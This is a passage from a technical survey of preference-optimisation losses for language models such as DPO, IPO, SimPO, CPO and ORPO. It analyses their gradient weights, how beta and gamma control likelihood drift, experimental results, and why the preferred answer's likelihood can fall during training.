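Once a pair's margin passes the target, smoothed DPO pushes it back much more gently than IPO does. Smoothed DPO's reverse push never exceeds $\beta\varepsilon$, which is a quarter of the starting push when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A pair that has overshot by 100 nats therefore has little influence on a batch under smoothed DPO but a large influence under IPO.

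### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and compare the average log-likelihood per token. They argue that this average is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text. Write $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the answers' lengths in tokens, $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$. SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(u - \gamma), \qquad u = \beta\left(\frac{z_w}{n_w} - \frac{z_l}{n_l}\right),$$

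where $u$ is the per-token gap times $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The weights on the two answers are

$$d_w = \frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma(\gamma - u), \qquad d_l = \frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - u).$$

These weights differ whenever the two responses differ in length. Mao and colleagues list only $\sigma(\gamma - u)$ as SimPO's constraint function, leaving out $\beta$ and both lengths. The gradient analysis in Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper includes them, and Chen and colleagues derive the same two weights.

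If both answers have $n$ tokens, a single factor $C = (\beta/n)\,\sigma(\gamma - u)$ reproduces the gradient. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300, the preferred answer's weight is three times as large, so no single $C$ can reproduce the gradient. The simplification does not affect Mao and colleagues' broader point that the gradient weakens as the two answers separate, since both weights contain the same sigmoid.

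Length normalization changes what the loss controls. A small enough SimPO step on a single pair cannot narrow the per-token gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but it can narrow the gap between their total log-likelihoods. DPO's loss stays the same when both answers' log-likelihoods change by the same total amount, whereas SimPO's stays the same when they change by the same average amount per token. For example, if every token in both answers loses 0.1 nats of log-likelihood, a 100-token answer loses 10 nats and a 300-token answer loses 30, but SimPO's loss does not change.

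Meng and colleagues argue for dividing by length because a longer answer contributes more tokens to DPO's gradient and can dominate training. When they trained SimPO without the division, the model gave the preferred answer a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one in pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. With the division, the preferred answer had the higher average log-likelihood whatever the difference in length.

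*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* calls $\gamma$ a target reward margin and compares it to IPO's target, but SimPO's loss keeps pushing the likelihoods apart after $u$ reaches $\gamma$. At that point the sigmoid is 0.5, so the push still has half its maximum strength. With $\gamma = 1$, the sigmoid is 0.73 for a pair with no per-token gap, and it stays positive at every separation. A larger $\gamma$ makes the push fade later, but no value of $\gamma$ reverses it.

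For two answers of equal length $n$, SimPO's constraint function is DPO's with a smaller $\beta$ and a shifted centre:

$$C_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = \beta'\,\sigma\big(-\beta'(z_w - z_l - c)\big), \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{n}, \quad c = \frac{\gamma n}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO gives a pair of 20-token answers a $\beta'$ of 0.1 and a centre at 10 nats. For 200-token answers, $\beta'$ is 0.01 and the centre is at 100 nats, and for 1,000-token answers they are 0.002 and 500 nats. SimPO's push therefore fades over a range of nats proportional to the answers' length, while DPO's range doesn't depend on length.

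### CPO, ORPO and R-DPO

CPO keeps DPO's logistic shape but applies it to the plain gap, and it adds an anchor term on the preferred answer. Its weights are

$$d_l = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z_w - z_l)\big), \qquad d_w = d_l + \lambda.$$

The anchor can supply most of the upward push on the preferred answer. Meng and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and values of $\beta$ up to 0.1 in their comparison. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of zero, the formula taken literally gives weights of 1.05 for the preferred answer and 0.05 for the rejected one, so the upward push is 21 times as strong as the downward push. This could explain why Chen and colleagues saw both likelihoods drift upward with CPO. But the ratio depends on the implementation. If the program averages the anchor term over 200 tokens, the weights are 0.055 and 0.05, close to the equal weights in DPO.

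Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines a full SFT loss with a pairwise term, and it can train a model without a separate SFT stage. Let $p_w = e^{z_w/n_w}$ and $p_l = e^{z_l/n_l}$, which are the geometric means of each answer's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma(r), \qquad r = \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}.$$

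Differentiating with respect to $z_w$ and $z_l$ gives

$$d_w = \frac{1}{n_w}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-r)}{1-p_w}\right), \qquad d_l = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-r)}{n_l(1-p_l)}.$$

For two 200-token answers with $\lambda = 1$ and both geometric means at 0.5, the weights start at 0.01 for the preferred answer and 0.005 for the rejected one. If the rejected answer's geometric mean falls to 0.1 while the preferred answer's stays at 0.5, the log-likelihood gap grows by 322 nats and the weights drop to 0.006 and 0.0006. The pairwise part of each weight shrinks slowly as the gap grows, while the SFT part of the preferred answer's weight stays constant at $1/n_w$.

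R-DPO (regularised DPO) changes DPO's constraint function to discourage long answers:

$$C_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta m - \alpha(n_w - n_l)\big).$$

R-DPO gives the preferred answer a weaker push when it is longer than the rejected one and a stronger push when it is shorter. The effect is large even at $\alpha = 0.05$, the smallest value that Meng and colleagues tried. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push starts at 0.0007 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and at 0.099 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns very little from pairs in which the preferred answer is much longer.

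### The constraint functions side by side

The table gives the weight on the rejected answer, $d_l$, and what differs for the preferred answer. The gap $z_w - z_l$ is written as $g$. The starting values are for a pair whose two answers score equally on the loss's own measure. This is always true for losses based on $m$ if training starts from the reference model.

| Loss | Measure | $d_l$ | $d_w$ | $d_l$ at the start | $d_l$ reaches zero at | Beyond that point |
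|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $m$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | same | $\beta/2$ | never | keeps fading |
| Smoothed DPO | $m$ | $\beta(\sigma(-\beta m)-\varepsilon)$ | same | $\beta(1/2-\varepsilon)$ | $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)/\beta$ | pulls back, at most $\beta\varepsilon$ |
| IPO | $m$ | $2(1/(2\tau)-m)$ | same | $1/\tau$ | $1/(2\tau)$ | pulls back without limit |
| R-DPO | $m$ and lengths | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m-\alpha(n_w-n_l))$ | same | $\beta\sigma(-\alpha(n_w-n_l))$ | never | keeps fading |
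| SLiC-HF (anchor on $y_w$) | $g$ | 1 if $g<\delta$, otherwise 0 | $d_l+\lambda$ | 1 | $\delta$ | only the anchor acts |
| CPO | $g$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta g)$ | $d_l+\lambda$ | $\beta/2$ | never | fades towards the anchor alone |
| SimPO | $u$ | $(\beta/n_l)\sigma(\gamma-u)$ | $(\beta/n_w)\sigma(\gamma-u)$ | $(\beta/n_l)\sigma(\gamma)$ | never | keeps fading |
| ORPO | $r$ | $\lambda\sigma(-r)/(n_l(1-p_l))$ | $(1+\lambda\sigma(-r)/(1-p_w))/n_w$ | $\lambda/(2n_l(1-p_l))$ | never | fades towards the SFT term alone |

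The absolute sizes are hard to compare across rows. IPO starts at 10 with $\tau = 0.1$ and DPO starts at 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$, but an optimiser such as Adam removes most of a constant difference in scale. How the push changes with separation is more informative.

### One pair under three losses

In this example, two answers of 200 tokens each start with a gap of zero under both the policy and the reference model, so the gap equals the margin throughout training. The example uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, $\tau = 0.1$ for IPO, and $\beta = 2$ with $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. The full constraint function is 0.1 times the sigmoid in the table for DPO, and 0.01 times the sigmoid for SimPO.

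| Gap (nats) | Gap per token | DPO sigmoid | SimPO sigmoid | IPO $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.69 | −30 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.0067 | 0.62 | −90 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | −190 |
| 300 | 1.5 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.12 | −590 |

At 100 nats, DPO's push is almost zero, while SimPO's still has 68% of its starting strength. Above 5 nats, IPO pushes in the opposite direction. IPO would not bring this pair near 100 nats on its own, so the lower rows show how it would respond if updates for other pairs had moved the pair there.

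A gap of 100 nats makes the preferred answer $e^{100}$ times as probable as the rejected one, but over 200 tokens this averages to a factor of about 1.65 per token. IPO's target of 5 nats averages to a factor of 1.025 per token over the same length.

The settings matter as much as the choice of loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's sigmoid at 100 nats would be 0.27, so its push would still have more than half its starting strength. With $\tau = 0.01$, IPO's target would be 50 nats. Much of the difference between DPO and SimPO in the table comes from SimPO's division by length, which gives it an effective $\beta$ of 0.01 for answers this long.

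### What measuring from the reference model changes

Whether a loss uses the gap or the margin matters for most real pairs, but not in the example, because the reference model there has no preference between the answers. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* describes each loss by the base policy it measures from. DPO and IPO use the reference model, while SLiC-HF, CPO and SimPO use a constant that drops out.

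When a pair has a reference gap of −60 nats, the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts with a push of 0.05 on this pair, as it does on every pair. Once the margin reaches 30 nats, the push has dropped to 0.0047, although the policy still favours the rejected answer by 30 nats. CPO's pairwise term starts with a push of almost 0.1 and stays close to that until the gap approaches zero. For a pair with a reference gap of +60 nats, DPO again starts at 0.05, but CPO's pairwise push starts at only 0.0002. The reference-based loss therefore pushes each pair toward a similar improvement over the reference, while the reference-free loss pushes each pair toward a similar final gap.

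*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang et al., 2024) plots DPO, IPO and SLiC as functions of the margin, which makes SLiC's hinge easy to compare with the other losses. However, the original SLiC-HF applies its hinge to the plain gap. At the start of training, a hinge on the margin would push every pair, including pairs that the original would not push.

With IPO, a pair can reach zero loss while the policy still ranks the answers wrongly. At zero loss, the policy's log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus $1/(2\tau)$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) therefore concludes that the policy keeps favouring the rejected answer whenever the reference gap is below $-1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, this threshold is −5 nats, or −0.025 nats per token for two 200-token answers. More training won't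 correct the ranking of such a pair, because the loss is already at its minimum.

DPO has a similar problem in practice. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the model gave the preferred answer a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. They see this as a mismatch between what DPO optimises and how the model generates text. It is less clearly a failure under DPO's original objective, because the optimal policy can rightly give an excellent but unusual answer a lower probability than a mediocre, common one.

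Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods also partly corrects for length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-likelihood in held-out data, where a stronger correlation suggests that a model has learned to favour longer responses. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, connect the two families by putting a uniform reference model into DPO. A uniform model gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the probability $1/V$, so the log-likelihood of an answer with $n$ tokens is $-n\log V$. The DPO margin becomes

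$$m = (z_w - z_l) + (n_w - n_l)\log V.$$

If the answers have the same length, the last term is zero and the margin equals the gap. Otherwise, the term is large. With the 131,000-token vocabulary of *Ministral 3*, $\log V$ is about 11.8, so a 10-token difference in length shifts the margin by 118 nats. Dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its length removes this term, because the uniform model then gives both answers the same average, $-\log V$, which cancels. The result is SimPO's loss with $\gamma = 0$.

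SimPO is therefore DPO with a uniform reference model, up to length normalisation and $\gamma$. Wu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods under the uniform model, scaled by $\beta$. They reason that the answers still have different chances of being selected because a reward model scored them differently. But a model that gives two answers of equal length different probabilities is not uniform. It seems better to treat $\gamma$ as a separate design choice, which shifts the sigmoid by the same amount for every pair.

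They also criticise both kinds of offset. In their data, the reference model's gap varied more or less randomly from batch to batch, so it carried little information about which answer was better. SimPO's constant ignores differences between pairs. Their loss replaces $\gamma$ with $\gamma + \alpha M^*$, where $M^*$ is the scaled margin $\beta m$, standardised across the training data and treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO again.

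This changes which pairs the loss weights most. A pair whose margin is one standard deviation above average has an offset of $\gamma + \alpha$, so its push fades at a larger margin. A pair with a below-average margin has a smaller offset and gets a weaker push than it would under SimPO. The adjustment partly undoes the usual effect of a constraint function, which is to shift weight from well-separated pairs to the rest. That could help if many of the low-margin pairs are mislabeled, but it could hurt if they are just hard to learn.

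In Meng and colleagues' setup, SimPO ran without a reference model and took about 20% less time and 10% less memory per processor than a standard DPO implementation. Dropping the reference model also removes the only term that ties the loss to the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence from the reference model on held-out preferred answers, which they attribute to the low learning rate, the variety of the training data and the general robustness of language models. None of these is part of the loss, and they accept that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

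## How far apart can the two likelihoods move?

In theory, DPO's margin never stops growing, but its final size in a real training run depends largely on $\beta$, which appears twice in DPO's constraint function, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Lowering $\beta$ lets a pair separate further before the sigmoid shrinks its update, but it also scales down every update through the factor in front.

Kruzhilov shows that at a fixed learning rate, a smaller $\beta$ can produce less drift from the reference model. Many developers would expect it always to produce more, because they think of $\beta$ only as the strength of the penalty on drift, which was its role in the KL-regularized objective that DPO came from.

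### The stopping margin

Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance, written here as $\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$. Once a pair's constraint function falls below it, further updates to that pair are negligible. The tolerance lumps together the noise in the gradients, the decline of the learning rate and the limited number of training steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$ gives $1 + e^{\beta m} = \beta/\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$, so training stops at

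$$m_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}} - 1\right).$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$, this formula has no positive solution. DPO's constraint function starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows, so the update is below the tolerance from the first step. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin rises steeply to a peak of about $0.28/\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$ nats at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}$. For larger $\beta$, the stopping margin declines because the factor $1/\beta$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

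The $\beta$ at which the peak occurs depends on the learning rate $\eta$. One step widens the margin by about $\eta\,C(m)\,K$, so a fixed minimum movement per step corresponds to a tolerance proportional to $1/(\eta K)$. Doubling the learning rate halves the tolerance, which in this model halves the $\beta$ at which the peak occurs and doubles the margin there.

### Measured drift at different values of β

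To test the formula, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preference judgements, using plain gradient descent for six passes through the data. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.04 nats per token at $\beta = 0.0005$, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. In a denser sweep, it peaked at about 1.00 nats per token, with $\beta$ between 0.0025 and 0.003. At that peak, the drift is large enough that a 200-token answer sampled from the policy is, on average, about 200 nats more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

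If the peak is at 0.00275, the middle of that interval, the tolerance is about 0.0006. The table compares the stopping margins implied by this tolerance with the measurements on held-out pairs.

| $\beta$ | Stopping margin from the formula (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 425 | 122 | 0.83 |
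| 0.0025 | 462 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 463 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula gives the ceiling for a single pair, which is two to four times higher than the measured averages. The rise and fall match well, but partly because the tolerance comes from the same sweep, so Kruzhilov treats the agreement as a check of internal consistency. Even in the dead zone, the mean margin reached 28 nats at $\beta = 0.001$, just inside the predicted boundary of 0.0012.

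Limited training produces a similar curve without any tolerance. In the one-pair solution for DPO, the margin satisfies $m + (e^{\beta m}-1)/\beta = \beta K t$. For a fixed amount of training $Kt$, the margin is largest when $\beta m = 2$. For example, training that brings a pair to a margin of 50 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ would bring it to the maximum, 85 nats, at $\beta \approx 0.023$. As $\beta$ falls below the value at the peak, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ but never drops to zero, which fits the movement seen inside the dead zone.

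The measured margin rises from 28 nats at $\beta = 0.001$ to 122 at 0.002, which is steeper than either model predicts, probably because $K$ is not constant. In these runs, the gradients grew as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a run that moved away early then moved faster.

### What AdamW hides

Most developers never encounter the dead zone because they train with Adam or its common variant AdamW. These optimizers divide each update by the size of recent gradients, which cancels the $\beta$ in front of the sigmoid. Only the $\beta$ inside the sigmoid still matters, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger margin, consistent with the usual interpretation.

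Meng and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO and found that, for both losses, raising $\beta$ reduced the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on held-out preferred answers. The reduction was sharper for DPO. With Mistral-7B, trained from a base model, a smaller $\beta$ allowed more drift but improved the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' answers. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little benefit. With the stronger Llama-3-Instruct, a large $\beta$ such as 10 sometimes worked better.

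The cancellation weakens when $\beta$ is tiny, because Adam adds a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$, to the gradient size to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradients are tiny too, this constant dominates the divisor and the update shrinks with $\beta$ again. Kruzhilov estimates from training logs that, at the start of training, this effect halves Adam's steps at $\beta \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and at $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF, another public preference dataset. Both values are thousands of times smaller than the 0.1 that developers often use. The threshold falls during training because the gradients grow.

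Runs with AdamW did stall at such extreme settings. Qwen3-4B stayed close to its reference model at $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and below, but learned clearly at $\beta = 0.001$. The estimated threshold can't fully explain the stall, because by that estimate Adam's steps at $\beta = 10^{-6}$ are still about 60% of their normal size, which should have been enough to move the policy. The discrepancy may arise because the estimate uses a single typical gradient size for all parameters, and parameters with much smaller gradients would lose far more of their step.

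### Why equal losses can hide different drift

DPO's loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin $m$ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 50 nats at $\beta = 0.02$ both give a loss of 0.31. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can change a lot while the loss barely falls. At $\beta = 0.001$, a margin of 100 nats lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.64, the same drop as a margin of 1 nat at $\beta = 0.1$.

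Kruzhilov shows the problem with two DPO runs on UltraFeedback, one with twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate of the other. The table gives averages over four repetitions. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2 and is corrected for answer length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, using only instructions where a program can check compliance.

| | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
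|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The two runs' losses differ by at most 0.001, yet one policy drifted almost three times as far in KL divergence and lost about 14 points of win rate. A developer could not tell from the loss which run was better.

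The losses converge because the learning rates offset $\beta$. At first, both margins grow at about the same speed, so $\beta m$ is larger in the run with the larger $\beta$ and its loss falls faster. Halfway through the first pass over the data, its validation loss was 0.566, compared with 0.573 for the other run. The sigmoid factor in its gradient also starts to shrink sooner, which lets the other run catch up. When the two values of $\beta m$ match, the run with the smaller $\beta$ has about twice the margin. The KL divergence can differ by more than a factor of two, since for small movements it grows with the square of the change in log-probabilities.

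Three other comparisons gave mixed support. With Ministral-3B on a version of UltraFeedback, the losses nearly coincided while the KL divergences differed by a factor of six to eight. On HelpSteer3 the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten, but sampling noise probably affects this ratio, because the smaller divergence was only 0.008 nats per token and the estimate was slightly negative early in that run. On HH-RLHF, the validation losses stayed up to 0.03 apart for much of the run. Matching the product of $\beta$ and the learning rate therefore often makes the loss curves similar but does not guarantee that they coincide.

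### A rescaled DPO loss

Kruzhilov proposes to separate $\beta$'s two jobs by dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}, \qquad C(m) = \sigma(-\beta m).$$

The constraint function now starts at 0.5 for every $\beta$. Its stopping margin, for a tolerance below 0.5, is

$$m_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}}{\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}},$$

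which has no dead zone and no peak. If training stops when the constraint function reaches 0.01, for instance, a pair gets to 46 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 460 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the linear loss $-m/2$, whose push never fades. As $\beta$ grows very large, it becomes a hinge that pushes only while the margin is negative.

For any positive $\beta$, dividing the loss by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and with plain gradient descent it is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Consistent with this, when Kruzhilov matched the learning rates on HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 54.9% for the standard loss and 55.5% for the rescaled one, a difference well within the noise. Rescaling makes $\beta$ easier to tune and the loss easier to interpret. In a single-run version of the UltraFeedback comparison,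 the final training losses were −17.5 at $\beta = 0.01$ and −9.0 at $\beta = 0.02$, which reflects the twofold difference in margin. The rescaled loss still depends only on the margin, so it doesn't indicate whether both likelihoods have risen or both have fallen.

### SimPO's γ

SimPO also has a $\beta$ with two jobs, but its constant $\gamma$ offers another way to control separation. The same stopping calculation, applied to the per-token gap, gives

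$$\frac{z_w}{n_w} - \frac{z_l}{n_l} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\gamma + \ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau_{\mathrm{stop}}} - 1\right)\right].$$

So $\gamma$ adds $\gamma/\beta$ nats per token to the separation, whatever the tolerance. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, which adds 0.2 to 0.75 nats per token, or 40 to 150 nats for a pair of 200-token answers. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the strength of the update much less. For a pair that starts with no per-token gap, the sigmoid that scales the initial update rises only from 0.62 to 0.82.

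Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered Mistral-7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% when training started from a base model, and from 32.1% to 30.9% when it started from the instruction-tuned version. DPO scored 15.1% and 26.8% in the same two settings, so SimPO beat it even without $\gamma$. With the base model, $\gamma$ accounted for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points with the instruction-tuned one.

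As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the preferred answer had the higher average log-likelihood in a growing share of held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. The preferred answers also became less likely on average, and more so at larger $\gamma$. Where the gap between preferred and rejected answers still widened, the likelihood of the rejected answers must have fallen even more. Meng and colleagues suggest that a larger $\gamma$ fits the preferences better but makes the likelihoods less well calibrated, and they warn that raising it too far can make the model's output degenerate. Their plots show whole distributions for a few settings, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

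The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the score it applies to. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) keeps SimPO's sigmoid and $\gamma$ but replaces the average log-likelihood with a measure of how token log-probabilities vary across an answer. Lowering every token's log-probability by the same amount leaves this measure unchanged, so the loss does not limit the gap between the two likelihoods, even for answers of equal length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this loss reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 49.0%, against 51.9% in the paper's own SimPO run, a difference close to the paper's estimated error. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a loss limits the drift of likelihoods.

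### Why one setting does not suit every pair

A single $\beta$ produces very different margins across a dataset. In the HelpSteer3 run at $\beta = 0.0025$, the median margin on held-out pairs was 87 nats, but 5% of pairs had margins above about 700. Some of this spread arises because some pairs of answers share more tokens than others.

The arithmetic pair from Mao and colleagues, "3 + 5 = 8" against "3 + 5 = 7", is an extreme case. Even if training created the pair's entire gap of 2.77 nats, DPO's sigmoid at $\beta = 0.1$ would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43. If the reference model already had this gap, the margin would be zero and the sigmoid would still be 0.50.

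Almost all further separation has to come from lowering the wrong digit's probability. The right digit already has a probability of 0.8, so its log-probability can rise by at most 0.22 nats. The wrong digit's log-probability has no lower limit, and DPO continues to push it down at nearly full strength.

A pair that differs in only one digit doesn't separate unusually fast. Everything before that digit cancels, so $K$ is small and each step widens the margin only a little. If a pair differs in 200 tokens whose gradients have similar lengths and unrelated directions, $K$ is about 200 times as large. But the 200 tokens share the movement, so each one starts out moving about as fast as the single digit. The single digit has to move much further before the push weakens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to a tenth of its initial strength once the margin has grown by about 29 nats, which takes about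 0.15 nats from each of the 200 tokens but all 29 from the single digit.

The table compares these two kinds of pair at different values of $\beta$. The last two columns give the factor by which training changes the odds between the answers. The first gives the factor when one token accounts for the whole margin, and the second gives the factor per token when the margin is split equally among 200 tokens.

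| $\beta$ | Margin at which the push falls to a tenth (nats) | Change in odds, one differing token | Change in odds per token, 200 differing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 294 | about $10^{128}$ | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 29 | about $6 \times 10^{12}$ | 1.16 |
| 1.06 | 2.8 | 16 | 1.014 |

A $\beta$ of 1.06 would suit the arithmetic pair, because the push would fade once the right digit is about 16 times as likely as the wrong one. For the longer pair, the same setting would make the push fade after a change of only 1.4% per token. Mao and colleagues warn of this problem when they say that a larger $\beta$ leads to underfitting on pairs with less overlap. Something similar happened across a whole dataset in the HelpSteer3 sweep, where raising $\beta$ from 0.0025 to 0.3 cut the mean margin from 152 to 12 nats and made the policy worse at favouring the preferred answers in held-out pairs.

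SimPO's division by length makes the problem worse for long solutions. If two 200-token solutions differ only in one digit, a gap of 2.77 nats averages to 0.014 nats per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's sigmoid falls only from 0.731 to 0.726. IPO handles this pair better. With $\tau = 0.1$, its push has dropped by more than half at 2.77 nats, and it stops at 5 nats, when the right digit is about 150 times as likely as the wrong one. But IPO applies the same 5-nat target to long, dissimilar answers, and none of these losses accounts for how many tokens differ between the two answers.

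Near-identical pairs are common in mathematics because correct solutions vary less than answers to open questions. Researchers have tried removing pairs that differ by only a few edits or adding an anchor term to the loss. Such pairs also motivated DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. Other methods vary the constraint itself. Kruzhilov points to $\beta$-DPO, for example, which adjusts $\beta$ during training according to the quality and difficulty of the data.

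### DPO on a purely mathematical dataset

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues tested whether DPO fails on mathematical data. They fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Mistral and Llama-3 on MetaMath, a synthetic collection of 395,000 mathematical problems with solutions. They then drew 12,800 of its problems at random and sampled 16 solutions to each from the fine-tuned model. They built a preference dataset from up to four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem. They trained both models on this dataset with DPO, CPO and their own loss, which has no pairwise constraint. Every 200 steps, they measured accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

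DPO improved accuracy slightly at first, then sharply reduced it. CPO and the paper's own loss avoided this collapse. Developers can catch the decline by testing accuracy during training, since the DPO loss can keep improving while the model gets worse at the task.

The experiment gives less support to the proposed cause. Mao and colleagues do not state the $\beta$ they used for DPO in this experiment, and they did not test a range of values or a dataset without near-identical pairs. They also do not report how similar the sampled solutions were. Two attempts at a word problem can take different routes to different answers, so many pairs may have differed in far more than one token.

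CPO's stable training also complicates the explanation. Its pairwise term has the same sigmoid as DPO's and a single $\beta$ for all pairs, so it should act just as weakly on near-identical solutions. Mao and colleagues plausibly credit the anchor term, but CPO also drops the reference model, and they did not test that change separately. Training DPO at several values of $\beta$, with and without the near-identical pairs, would show more directly whether a weak constraint caused the collapse.

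## Why does the preferred answer lose probability too?

The same parameters produce both answers in a pair, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely also changes the probability of the preferred one. If the two answers have similar score vectors, this side effect can outweigh the direct increase in the preferred answer's probability, which then falls even though raising it would lower the loss.

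### How fast each likelihood moves

Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ again be the weights on the two score vectors. Very small steps of gradient descent move the parameters at the rate $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$. To find how fast a log-likelihood changes, we take the inner product of its own score vector with this movement:

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt} = d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l\, s_w\cdot s_l, \qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt} = d_w\, s_w\cdot s_l - d_l\lVert s_l\rVert^2.$$

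In the first equation, $d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2$ is the direct effect of raising the preferred answer's probability, and $d_l\,s_w\cdot s_l$ is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. Chen and colleagues find that the inner product is usually positive in fine-tuning, so the side effect usually lowers the preferred answer's probability. In the second equation, a positive inner product also weakens the suppression of the rejected answer.

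Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the same rates for a single training step. They call this mutual dependence gradient entanglement. (Their appendix omits a minus sign in the gradient of the general loss, but the rates that follow are correct.)

When both weights equal $C$, as in DPO and IPO, the rates become

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt} = C\left(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - s_w\cdot s_l\right), \qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt} = C\left(s_w\cdot s_l - \lVert s_l\rVert^2\right).$$

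A positive $C$ does not change the sign of either rate. For a single pair, the constraint function therefore sets how fast the preferred likelihood moves, and the score vectors determine whether it rises or falls.

Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the score vectors $s_w$ of the preferred answer and $s_l$ of the rejected answer. The preferred answer loses probability when $\rho > \lVert s_w\rVert/\lVert s_l\rVert$. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so this happens only if $s_l$ is longer than $s_w$. If $s_w$ is longer, a high cosine makes both likelihoods rise.

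If $\lVert s_w\rVert = 1$, $\lVert s_l\rVert = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the inner product is 1.2. Under DPO, $z_w$ then changes at a rate of $C(1 - 1.2) = -0.2C$ and $z_l$ at a rate of $C(1.2 - 2.25) = -1.05C$. The margin grows at a rate of $0.85C$, so the loss falls even though both answers become less likely.

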